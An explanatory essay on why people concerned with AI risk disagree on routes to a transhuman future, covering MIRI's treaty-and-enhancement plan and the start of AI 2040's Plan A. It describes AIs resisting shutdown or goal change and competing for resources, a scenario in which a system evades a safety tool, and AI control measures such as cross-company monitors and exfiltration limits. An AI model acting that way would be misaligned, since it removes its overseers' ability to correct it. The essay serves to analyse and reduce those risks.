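# Why people worried about AI risk disagree on the path to a good transhuman future, and how the disagreement could be reduced

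## The shared goal and how a choice of strategy depends on facts

For more than thirty years, a loose community of philosophers, programmers and futurists has discussed how technology might help people overcome the present limits of human life, and what could go wrong on the way. Many members hope that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will cure disease and greatly lengthen life, but many of them also fear that it could kill everyone. They want much the same future but disagree about how to reach it. Some want to halt AI and enhance human beings first. Others want to slow AI by treaty, others want to build it carefully at the leading companies, and others want to spread power and defences so widely that no single system or group can dominate.

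A transhuman future is one in which people have used technology to move well beyond present human limits of lifespan, health or intelligence. The movement behind this goal calls itself transhumanism, which the philosopher Max More defined in 1990. *What is Transhumanism?*, a set of questions and answers that members have revised since the late 1990s, describes it as the view that people can and should fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by ending ageing and increasing mental and physical abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky all contributed to that document, but they later came to quite different views of the danger from AI.

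### What counts as success and as failure

Longer lives and sharper minds do not guarantee a future worth having. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguished "human", meaning what people are, from "humane", meaning what people, being human, wish they were. A humane future fits what human values would become on reflection, which may differ from what people ask for today. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Nothing is wrong with Fred's values, but because he is mistaken about where the diamond is, giving him box A would respect his decision without getting him what he wants.

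Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same step to everyone and goes much further. It is the wish people would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had grown up together. Yudkowsky proposed that the first very powerful AI should estimate this wish and act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. If their extrapolated selves would reject the whole scheme, the AI should replace itself with something they prefer, or shut down. He meant this as a way to ask humanity what it wants, so that the programmers would not have to specify the right morality on the first attempt. He treated the details as provisional, demoting some of the rules before he finished the essay and warning that he might scrap the idea within a year. Critics dispute whether people would consent to it.

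An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Bostrom's 2013 classification has four kinds: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which civilisation survives but never comes near the technology that is possible; a flawed version of technological maturity, such as a world in which robots keep everyone safe but leave no one free; and ruin after civilisation has reached maturity successfully. Stagnation counts because the loss is measured against what could have been. If people go on ageing and dying as they do now until the species ends, almost everything that transhumanists hope for will never happen.

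The goal of a transhuman future makes a permanent ban on AI unattractive even to many who fear AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a debate between Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the movement, in which some participants called the failure to build AI an existential risk in its own right. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile critique, infers that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would also count never building superintelligence as a catastrophe. This is the critic's inference rather than their own statement, but it fits the goal. Someone who holds the goal can support a halt as a delay, or in combination with another way past human limits.

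### Why AI could decide the matter

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some philosophers doubt that the idea is coherent, because intelligence may be a collection of abilities that can't be measured on a common scale. Bostrom responds by imagining a mind that thinks like a human but a trillion times faster.

One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain that this could happen fast because, once AI is about as good as people at AI research, each gain in its intelligence also speeds up further gains. They add that even without superintelligence, millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, running much of the economy and its weapons, could come into conflict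 with people and win.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, or goals that are good. Yudkowsky illustrates failure with an AI whose makers train it to make humans smile, and which fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. Its behavior matched their intention until it became powerful enough to satisfy the training signal in a way they didn't intend. Yudkowsky ranked three tasks by theoretical difficulty, from easiest to hardest: keeping a well-specified goal fixed while an AI rewrites itself, choosing something good for the AI to do, and finding a way to frame goals that doesn't automatically lead to human extinction, as the goal of making people smile would.

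### The arguments of 2010 to 2013

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI safe. He and Hanson had argued in 2008 about how abruptly AI might overtake humanity, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects that exchange. Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, was one of the Institute's friendliest critics. He had held the title of Director of Research there, and the Institute had helped fund his OpenCog project.

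Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, attacked the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He had found no careful argument for it, so he assembled one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with a rough copy of them would soon drift away from anything people could accept.
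3. At some level of ability an AI will fairly probably improve itself in a sudden leap, a "hard takeoff", that people cannot stop.
4. A leap that starts from any design without such a proof will very probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the premise about random minds plausible but doubted the others. He wrote that human values have survived millennia of change, and he expected a hard takeoff only after AI had fairly gradually and visibly reached the level of a very intelligent human. He therefore wanted to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics by experiment, and then let humanity decide whether to go on, pause, or set up an AI guardian. He also argued that delay would harm people, and described avoiding beneficial AI because of speculative worries as "killing my grandma".

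Goertzel wanted the same future as his opponents. He hoped to become a "transhuman superbeing" himself, and to let anyone who preferred it remain an ordinary human. Two years later he debated the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of their shared beliefs, including that involuntary death is bad and that technology can prevent it. They disagreed about whether there would be warning before AI became dangerous. Goertzel's plan works if early systems are safe to study, but the premise of a sudden leap implies that they are not.

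Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, came from outside the movement. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he said that the Institute's people had values that overlapped strongly with GiveWell's and that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but he declined to recommend donations. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why in detail. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the Institute built an AI with a goal it believed to be safe and a hundred brilliant people had checked the argument. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a discussion page that followed, opened with the obvious reply that a team that does not try for a safe goal will do worse.

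Karnofsky's third option was advanced AI that works as a tool, like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but does not drive the car. He thought the Institute increased the risk by planning for agents that act. He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals, and answered that such people would ignore safety theory too. The objection has held up better than his hope for tools. Cappelen and colleagues describe the major AI laboratories as working towards AI employees, which need to pursue long-term goals.

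Shortly before Karnofsky's critique appeared, Muehlhauser (2012) began a series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, for readers who already accepted both the risk and the promise of AI and wanted to know what to do. Its open questions included how to reduce the risk of an arms race, how hard it would be to design a safe AI, and how sudden the takeoff would be. In the comments, a researcher from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reported that, if he remembered correctly, his colleagues gave each step of the argument for catastrophe (AI this century, then a sudden takeoff, then doom) a probability between 20 and 80 per cent, and all the steps together roughly 10 to 20 per cent. He was more worried than his colleagues and about as worried as the Singularity Institute, but he rejected its plan because he doubted that anyone could finish a provably safe design in time. He preferred to explore whole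 brain emulation (running a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain did) and systems that only answer questions.

### Facts, values and words

That researcher and the Institute disagreed about what a strategy would cause, which is a question of fact. A dispute about values concerns what is worth causing. Fred's boxes suggest a way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart. If both people would choose the same strategy once they saw what each one would bring about, their disagreement was about facts.

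Real disputes often mix questions of fact and value. The Lifeboat Foundation describes a four-hour conversation in which Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Mark Miller, who share similar long-term goals, reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty banning everyone from building superintelligence. Miller thinks a pause would make a singleton (one power that controls everything) more likely, and he regards that as the greatest danger. Whether a pause favours a singleton is a question of fact, but how bad a singleton would be compared with the other dangers is at least partly a question of value.

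Differing or missing definitions also cause confusion. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's power to direct their own lives as failures to survive. They do not count a world in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of private freedom. Someone who also calls that world doom will state a higher probability of doom than they do, even if both expect the same events. Goertzel similarly complained that nobody had said what "provably" safe meant, since any proof about a real-world machine rests on assumptions that someone has to find reasonable.

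### Survival stories and what each one calls for

Cappelen and colleagues begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. They identify four main ways a premise could be false and raise a difficulty for each.

- In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard. The money, the talent and the recent progress all count against it. If it is true, safety work should turn to smaller harms such as misinformation.
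- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Each developer gains by continuing while everyone bears the risk, so no single player can stop the race. Believers in this story should prepare to turn AI accidents into support for a ban.
- In alignment, powerful systems have goals that give them no reason to destroy people. Mere indifference would do, but AI systems and people would still compete for resources and control. This story favours technical research, and also treating AI systems well enough that they are content to coexist.
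- In oversight, people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Every safeguard passes through something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up. This story calls for investment in monitoring and in ways of switching systems off.

Some of this advice conflicts. In one of their scenarios, a safety tool stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. As a result, nobody is alarmed enough to ban further work, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the tool and kills everyone. Someone who believes in oversight would fund that tool, but someone who believes in bans has to ask whether its success removes the warning that would have led to a ban and saved everyone. The authors do not conclude that people should let any particular accident happen.

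Reasonable-looking guesses about the four stories can also lead to very different estimates of the chance of destruction. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of success given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent, and if each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 0.01 per cent.

The scheme is of limited use for choosing a path to a transhuman future, for two reasons. First, it covers survival over a few thousand years, which makes oversight look less promising because the risk of failure builds up over time. A plan that needs monitoring to work for only ten or twenty years accumulates much less risk. Second, survival is only part of the goal. A ban that lasted for millennia would count as a survival story, but it would also be permanent stagnation unless people found another way past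 their present limits.

### A worked example

Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, both value a good future at 1 and any catastrophe at 0, and must choose between halting AI by treaty and building it carefully now. Let h be the chance that the treaty holds, e the chance of a good future if it does, and r the chance of a good future from the rushed race that follows if the treaty fails. Let a be the chance of a good future from careful building. The expected value of halting is then h×e + (1−h)×r, and the expected value of careful building is a.

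Ann thinks alignment is hard and treaties are feasible, so her estimates are h = 0.5, e = 0.9, r = 0.1 and a = 0.3. Halting scores 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 and building scores 0.30, so she prefers halting. Ben thinks alignment is fairly easy and the treaty will probably collapse, so his estimates are h = 0.1, e = 0.9, r = 0.5 and a = 0.8. Halting scores 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.54 and building scores 0.80, so he prefers building.

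| Ben's beliefs | Halting | Building | His choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His own | 0.54 | 0.80 | Build |
| With Ann's view of the treaty (h) | 0.70 | 0.80 | Build |
| With Ann's view of alignment (a and r) | 0.18 | 0.30 | Build |
| With both | 0.50 | 0.30 | Halt |

The table changes a and r together because both reflect how hard alignment is. If Ben adopted Ann's value of a but kept his own r, he would switch strategies at once, by 0.54 to 0.30, but he would then believe that a rushed race goes better than a careful project.

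Ben would still favour building if he accepted Ann's view of alignment, because he expects the treaty to fail. Halting is better only if h, the chance that the treaty holds, is greater than (a−r)/(e−r). That chance must be above 75 per cent on Ben's view of alignment and above 25 per cent on Ann's. With these numbers, the case for halting depends on both of Ann's beliefs, so she would switch to building if she adopted either of Ben's. Building beats halting by 0.30 to 0.18 if she adopts only his view of the treaty, and by 0.80 to 0.70 if she adopts only his view of alignment.

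A third person, Carla, shares all of Ann's probabilities but gives great weight to the people who would die during a halt, as Goertzel did with his grandmother. She therefore values a good future that comes after a halt at only 0.5. For her, halting scores 0.275 and building scores 0.30, so she chooses to build, even though she and Ann agree on the facts. A change in her probabilities could still change her choice. If she came to think that the treaty had a 60 per cent chance of holding, halting would score 0.31, and she would choose it over building.

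## Stop AI and enhance people first

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Under their plan, governments would first use a treaty to stop the development of more capable AI. People would then use the time to raise human intelligence, and the enhanced people would work out how to build a superintelligence safely.

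Enhancement would keep a transhuman future possible while AI is halted. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about AI, uses the name Plan S for a strategy of stopping frontier AI by international agreement.

### Why present methods would fail

MIRI's *The Problem* begins by claiming that AI will not stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Developers can give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

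MIRI also expects a superintelligence to pursue goals persistently, whether or not it has anything like human desires. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that replans whenever an opponent blocks it and always plays to win. Companies want AI that can carry out long projects, which require similar persistence in an unpredictable world. But such a system has reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, since either would make the goal harder to reach. Resources and influence help with almost any goal, so the system would also compete with people for them.

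An AI's persistence in pursuing its goal would be welcome if the goal were good, but MIRI doubts that developers can ensure this. It distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting a chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental. Developers create a modern AI through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as they want. They do not write its goals by hand, and they cannot tell from the numbers what it will aim at in new circumstances.

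MIRI compares AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to good nutrition until they invented junk food. Similarly, training an AI to be helpful might give it goals that lead to helpful behaviour only under the conditions of training. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

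### Only one critical try

Engineers usually deal with this kind of ignorance by building something, watching it fail and correcting it. That may not work for AI, according to the book's online supplement, which *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes. Researchers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and the alignment then has to hold under the new conditions once the AI has that power. If it doesn't, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

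Critics often take this to mean that experiments on weaker systems are useless. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims, and expected researchers to learn a great deal from trial and error. *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) returns to the point, using the examples of failed space probes and the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany defeated in 1940. France had plenty of experience of war, but it could not try again after the line failed. Several readers who commented on the essay concluded that the real dispute is over how much of what people learn from weak systems will still apply to a superintelligence.

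*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical essay, reconstructs the argument similarly. In this version, developers will train AI agents on tasks that people can easily grade, in settings where the agents cannot cause a disaster. Nobody can predict what the agents will do once they are far more intelligent and have far more options. The essay considers this a much weaker case than Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Their plan depends on most lessons from those settings not carrying over, because otherwise careful companies could learn what they need as they go.

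### Why more time would not be enough

A halt gives researchers time, but Yudkowsky doubts that time alone would be enough. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes his guess that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would choose a plausible-sounding non-solution and kill everyone at the end.

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, argues that people are not yet capable enough for their belief that they have solved alignment to be good evidence that they have. Medieval alchemists sincerely thought they were close to making gold. Science usually survives such errors because experiments expose them, but an error about superintelligence could be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers who can reach the right answer from slight evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity. They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein would notice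 their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they will not.

Supporters of this path reject handing the alignment problem to AI instead. They argue that an AI that could solve what the best researchers cannot would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and that those researchers could not reliably check its answer. Humans, by contrast, are "pre-aligned", in that even the cleverest people share most of the basic motives of everyone else.

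But Einstein is an awkward example. Despite his genius, he spent his last decades attached to a failing idea, a unified field theory that other physicists did not accept. No one can test the conjecture that even more intelligent people would have better judgement until such people exist.

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a more general argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk. It would also be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably help. But someone who thinks that clever AI researchers are the main source of danger could reject the first claim. The argument is more convincing once a treaty has stopped those researchers from building more capable AI, which is why the order of the two steps matters.

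Enhanced people might also help without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the book's website, suggests that they could design better treaties and institutions. Faster progress in medicine and science would also weaken the case for rushing to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the success of enhancement very uncertain, but recommend it as the most promising of several approaches that humanity should try after a shutdown.

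### The draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team worked out much of the detail on the halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it from day to day. Both countries would have to take part, because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

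**Limits on training.** Developers train an AI by performing a vast number of arithmetical operations, which they count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The draft sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
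| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban would cover new models trained with as much compute as several existing ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limits are low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models.

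**Chip tracking.** Inspectors need to find the hardware that could be used for a banned run. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that come only from the Dutch company ASML. The Technical Body would monitor this supply chain and track new chips. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption and intelligence services. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility.

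The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, which is a reasonable rate for training, a developer who hid a cluster of that size would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the training limit.

**Limits on research.** Better algorithms would undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After four years, about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ does now, and the hidden cluster could finish in 18 days. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match abilities someone else has already reached might actually fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, the protection would disappear in little more than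 a year.

The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training, better AI chips, and training spread across many sites. Governments would enforce this through interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and a dedicated agency in each country. The authors think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They say they dislike restricting research, and compare the rules with American secrecy about nuclear weapons.

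Inspectors at the monitored facilities would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. If they could not tell, the facility would have to close. Members could demand short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and the United States and China would also use their own spies and satellites. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, the first author, acknowledged that distinguishing harmless from dangerous uses of AI is hard and that some of the methods may not be feasible.

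**Enforcement.** A member would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. Penalties would begin with sanctions, visa bans and seizing hardware. As a last resort, members could carry out cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility developing superintelligence, whether or not its country had joined. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the project stopped. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, and the others could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

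Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI, and that governments could abuse its surveillance powers. They reply that whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence could gain far more power than the agreement would give anyone. They also admit that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI proposes starting with small steps, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Scher and colleagues thought the draft would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but if governments waited until AI could automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control the use of models as well as their training.

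The treaty's conditions for ending the halt also do little to address Yudkowsky's fear. They might include a strong field of alignment research with years of success, and agreement among experts that its methods work. Unenhanced researchers could meet both conditions and still be wrong, as the alchemists were. If Yudkowsky is right about such researchers, the treaty would need to require enhancement or some equally strong safeguard before the halt ends.

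### Routes to greater intelligence

Intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence by biological or technical means. If it were easy, evolution might already have done it. Benson-Tilsen calls this constraint Algernon's law in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). If greater intelligence helps people to reproduce, any change that raises it must either have a drawback or have been out of evolution's reach. People could get round this constraint by, for example, selecting for intelligence more strongly than evolution did or using resources that our ancestors lacked.

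In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, reads each embryo's DNA and implants the one with the highest polygenic score, which predicts a trait from the small effects of many genetic variants. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated the possible gain by assuming that the genetic part of intelligence varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so perfect selection from ten embryos would add about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Perfect selection from a hundred would add about 19. Real scores capture only part of the genetic difference. If the correlation between score and true genetic value is 0.5, the gain from ten embryos is about 6 points.

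Parents can already buy embryo scores that include predicted IQ, which the American company Herasight began to offer in 2025. The gain in IQ might matter to a family, but it is far too small to produce many people smarter than Einstein.

Repeated selection could produce larger gains. A laboratory would make eggs and sperm from the cells of the best embryos, combine them into new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom put the upper limit at 65 IQ points after five rounds of choosing the best embryo in ten. The method depends on making healthy human eggs and sperm from other cells. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made eggs with DNA from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

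**Editing embryos.** Scientists could change many genetic variants directly, in the embryo or in the cells that become eggs and sperm, rather than choosing among the variants that parents pass on. Some advocates think strong genetic methods could raise intelligence by at least 30 IQ points (2 standard deviations) in a single generation, and quite possibly by 45 to 90. They consider success likely within a couple of decades. No experiment supports these figures, and the advocates are unsure whether the effects of so many favourable variants would keep adding up.

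The work is at an early stage. A 2025 paper by Peter Visscher and colleagues, which the book's website recommends, models editing many genetic variants to prevent disease and does not address intelligence. The start-up Preventive, which announced about $30 million in funding in 2025, also presents its research on heritable editing as disease prevention. Many countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The podcast Clearer Thinking lists this kind of engineering alongside nuclear and chemical weapons in an episode with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, about whether humanity can restrain dangerous technology. Such restraint gives hope for an AI treaty, but it is also an obstacle to enhancing people, the second half of the plan.

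**Enhancing adults.** Enhancing living adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. In a 2023 essay, two advocates, Denecke and Korpan, argued that scientists might be able to raise intelligence significantly by editing genes throughout an adult brain. One of them has since called the essay far too optimistic, because the plan would require breakthroughs in both gene editing and delivering the edits to brain cells. Brain-computer interfaces might give people faster access to memory, calculation or one another, but even sympathetic researchers consider large gains in problem-solving speculative.

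### Whole brain emulation

Emulation would copy a mind instead of improving a brain. Scientists would preserve a brain, scan it finely enough to record its cells and their connections, and convert the scan into a model of how each cell behaves. They would then run the model on a computer with a simulated body or other source of input. An accurate emulation would at first be no cleverer than the original person, but it could run faster and be copied. A researcher emulated at a hundred times the speed of a brain could do a century of thinking in a year and work with many copies of herself.

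The scans have improved quickly. In 2024 an international group published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines when and how strongly each cell responds. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that the necessary technology might exist around the middle of this century, though with wide uncertainty.

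Research on emulation could also increase the risk from AI. Emulating a particular person requires an accurate copy of that person's brain, but engineers could build a brain-like AI using only the general principles by which brains learn, which a partial scan might reveal years earlier. Such an AI could have human-like abilities without the motives that make people "pre-aligned". Advocates of emulation would therefore want scanning to advance faster than theories of how the brain learns, but scientists use scans to develop those theories.

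A halt might limit this danger, but it could also cover the emulations. The draft agreement defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and an emulation clearly fits this definition. An emulation would probably also need more hardware than the agreement lets anyone run without supervision. Unless negotiators wrote an exception, running an emulated researcher might require the Technical Body's permission.

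### How long the halt would have to last

Suppose strong embryo editing becomes available ten years after the treaty begins. The first children are born a year later and need about 25 years to become capable researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large number of such researchers to need years or decades for alignment. If they take ten to twenty years, the treaty must last 46 to 56 years.

Even a small yearly risk of collapse builds up over such a period. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the treaty has a 63 per cent chance of lasting 46 years. At 2 per cent the chance falls to 39 per cent, and at 5 per cent to 9 per cent. Ann, who needed a chance above 25 per cent in the earlier example, would still favour a halt at a yearly risk of 2 per cent. Ben needed more than 75 per cent, so even a yearly risk of 1 per cent would be too high for him. The comparison is rough, because a treaty that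 collapsed after 30 years might leave the world better prepared than one that failed at once.

If adult enhancement or brain emulation worked, it would remove the 25-year wait, but both are more speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement is too slow to compete with AI development. They say it is no answer to a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers could not win a race against the AI companies. They therefore consider the halt indispensable and enhancement one possible use of the time it provides.

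### Whether enhanced people would be safe

Greater intelligence might also change what people want. A commenter on the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected that the hard part of alignment is raising a mind's intelligence while preserving its preferences, and that this is as much a problem for people as for machines. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two cases differ in degree. Modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else, and would not need to stay sane while becoming millions of times smarter. The reply is more convincing for a gain of 30 IQ points than for one of 90, which would take people well beyond the range anyone has observed.

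Another worry is that enhanced people could have bad motives. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, one participant imagined engineered geniuses who turned out to be psychopaths and planned to murder everyone else. Another considered such problems much easier than AI, but agreed that mass genetic changes could be irreversible once they had spread through the population. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the danger of a power grab. They would begin with visibly altruistic people, enhance intelligence slowly, and place the researchers in institutions with good incentives. However, embryos cannot be chosen for altruism they have already shown, so with them the plan would depend heavily on upbringing and on selection among the adults.

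### Allies who reject the goal

Many supporters of a halt do not want enhanced humans. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support for building it. Signing it required no belief in transhumanism. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump who had written the foreword to *Dark Aeon*, Joe Allen's book against transhumanism. The campaigner Holly Elmore also wants a pause but has objections to Yudkowsky's outlook.

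Yudkowsky and Soares offer people who oppose enhancement an alliance: everyone who wants to survive should first cooperate to shut down frontier AI, and only later argue about whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized". This widens support for the treaty, but if the opponents of enhancement won that later argument, people would have to either solve alignment with the minds they have now, which Yudkowsky expects to fail, or keep the ban for good and give up much of what transhumanists hope for.

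## Slow AI by treaty and use human-level AI to prepare for what follows

A halt that waits for enhanced children to grow up and solve alignment might have to last half a century. Other people who fear superintelligence propose a shorter route, in which governments would slow AI by treaty, let it reach about the level of the best human experts, hold it there, and use it to work out how to build superintelligence safely. The most detailed version is Plan A, the course recommended in the AI Futures Project's year-by-year scenario, *AI 2040*.

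Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast. The authors assume that the American government makes good decisions, then try to predict what would follow. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it the least bad plan they knew of when they announced *AI 2040*.

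### Plan A year by year

In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that China could plausibly agree because it has similar fears about losing control of AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. Alexander wrote some of the scenario but speaks only for himself.

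The two governments would inspect each other's chips and data centres, so they would not have to trust each other. Other countries with large AI programmes or a role in making chips would join later. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, add that each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check, with no single global regulator.

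Companies would have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, though customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then spot unsafe practices and see what values a company was putting into its AI. Publication would also weaken the incentive to race. A company's main advantage over its rivals is better algorithms, and it gains less from finding new ones if it has to share them. Companies that had fallen behind would catch up, and dozens around the world would reach the frontier. The plan is meant to spread AI capabilities this widely because a few people with sole control of very capable AI could use it to take power.

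From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a limit that the United States and China raise together. The plan forecasts that even this controlled progress will make the economy grow by about 85 per cent a year by 2032 or 2033. Growth that fast could start another arms race. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, America would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Governments therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and limit the number of robots and chips. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, the American limits for 2032 are 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. The government also pays every citizen a dividend, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs.

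The main pause begins around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost every task. Researchers do not yet assume that these systems are aligned. They rely on control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious damage even if it wants to:

- Data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices.
- AI systems from other companies and countries watch each model's actions and report anything suspicious to people.
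- Researchers deliberately create misaligned AI in sealed conditions to learn what it can do, and other teams keep attacking the security.

The researchers first use these systems to produce AI they can trust to do honest alignment work, and then hand over much more of the research to it. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking in one year, but the useful amount could be far smaller because people would still have to check the results. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of notes by Greenblatt and his co-author Thomas Larsen, identifies human understanding as the likely bottleneck while AI remains under control.

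Around 2040, if researchers are very confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them final control over the most dangerous powers, such as nuclear weapons. Elected and other leaders still make policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles if a leader ordered it for no reason. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says that this pace suits the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the aligned systems wanted that long to be sure of the next step.

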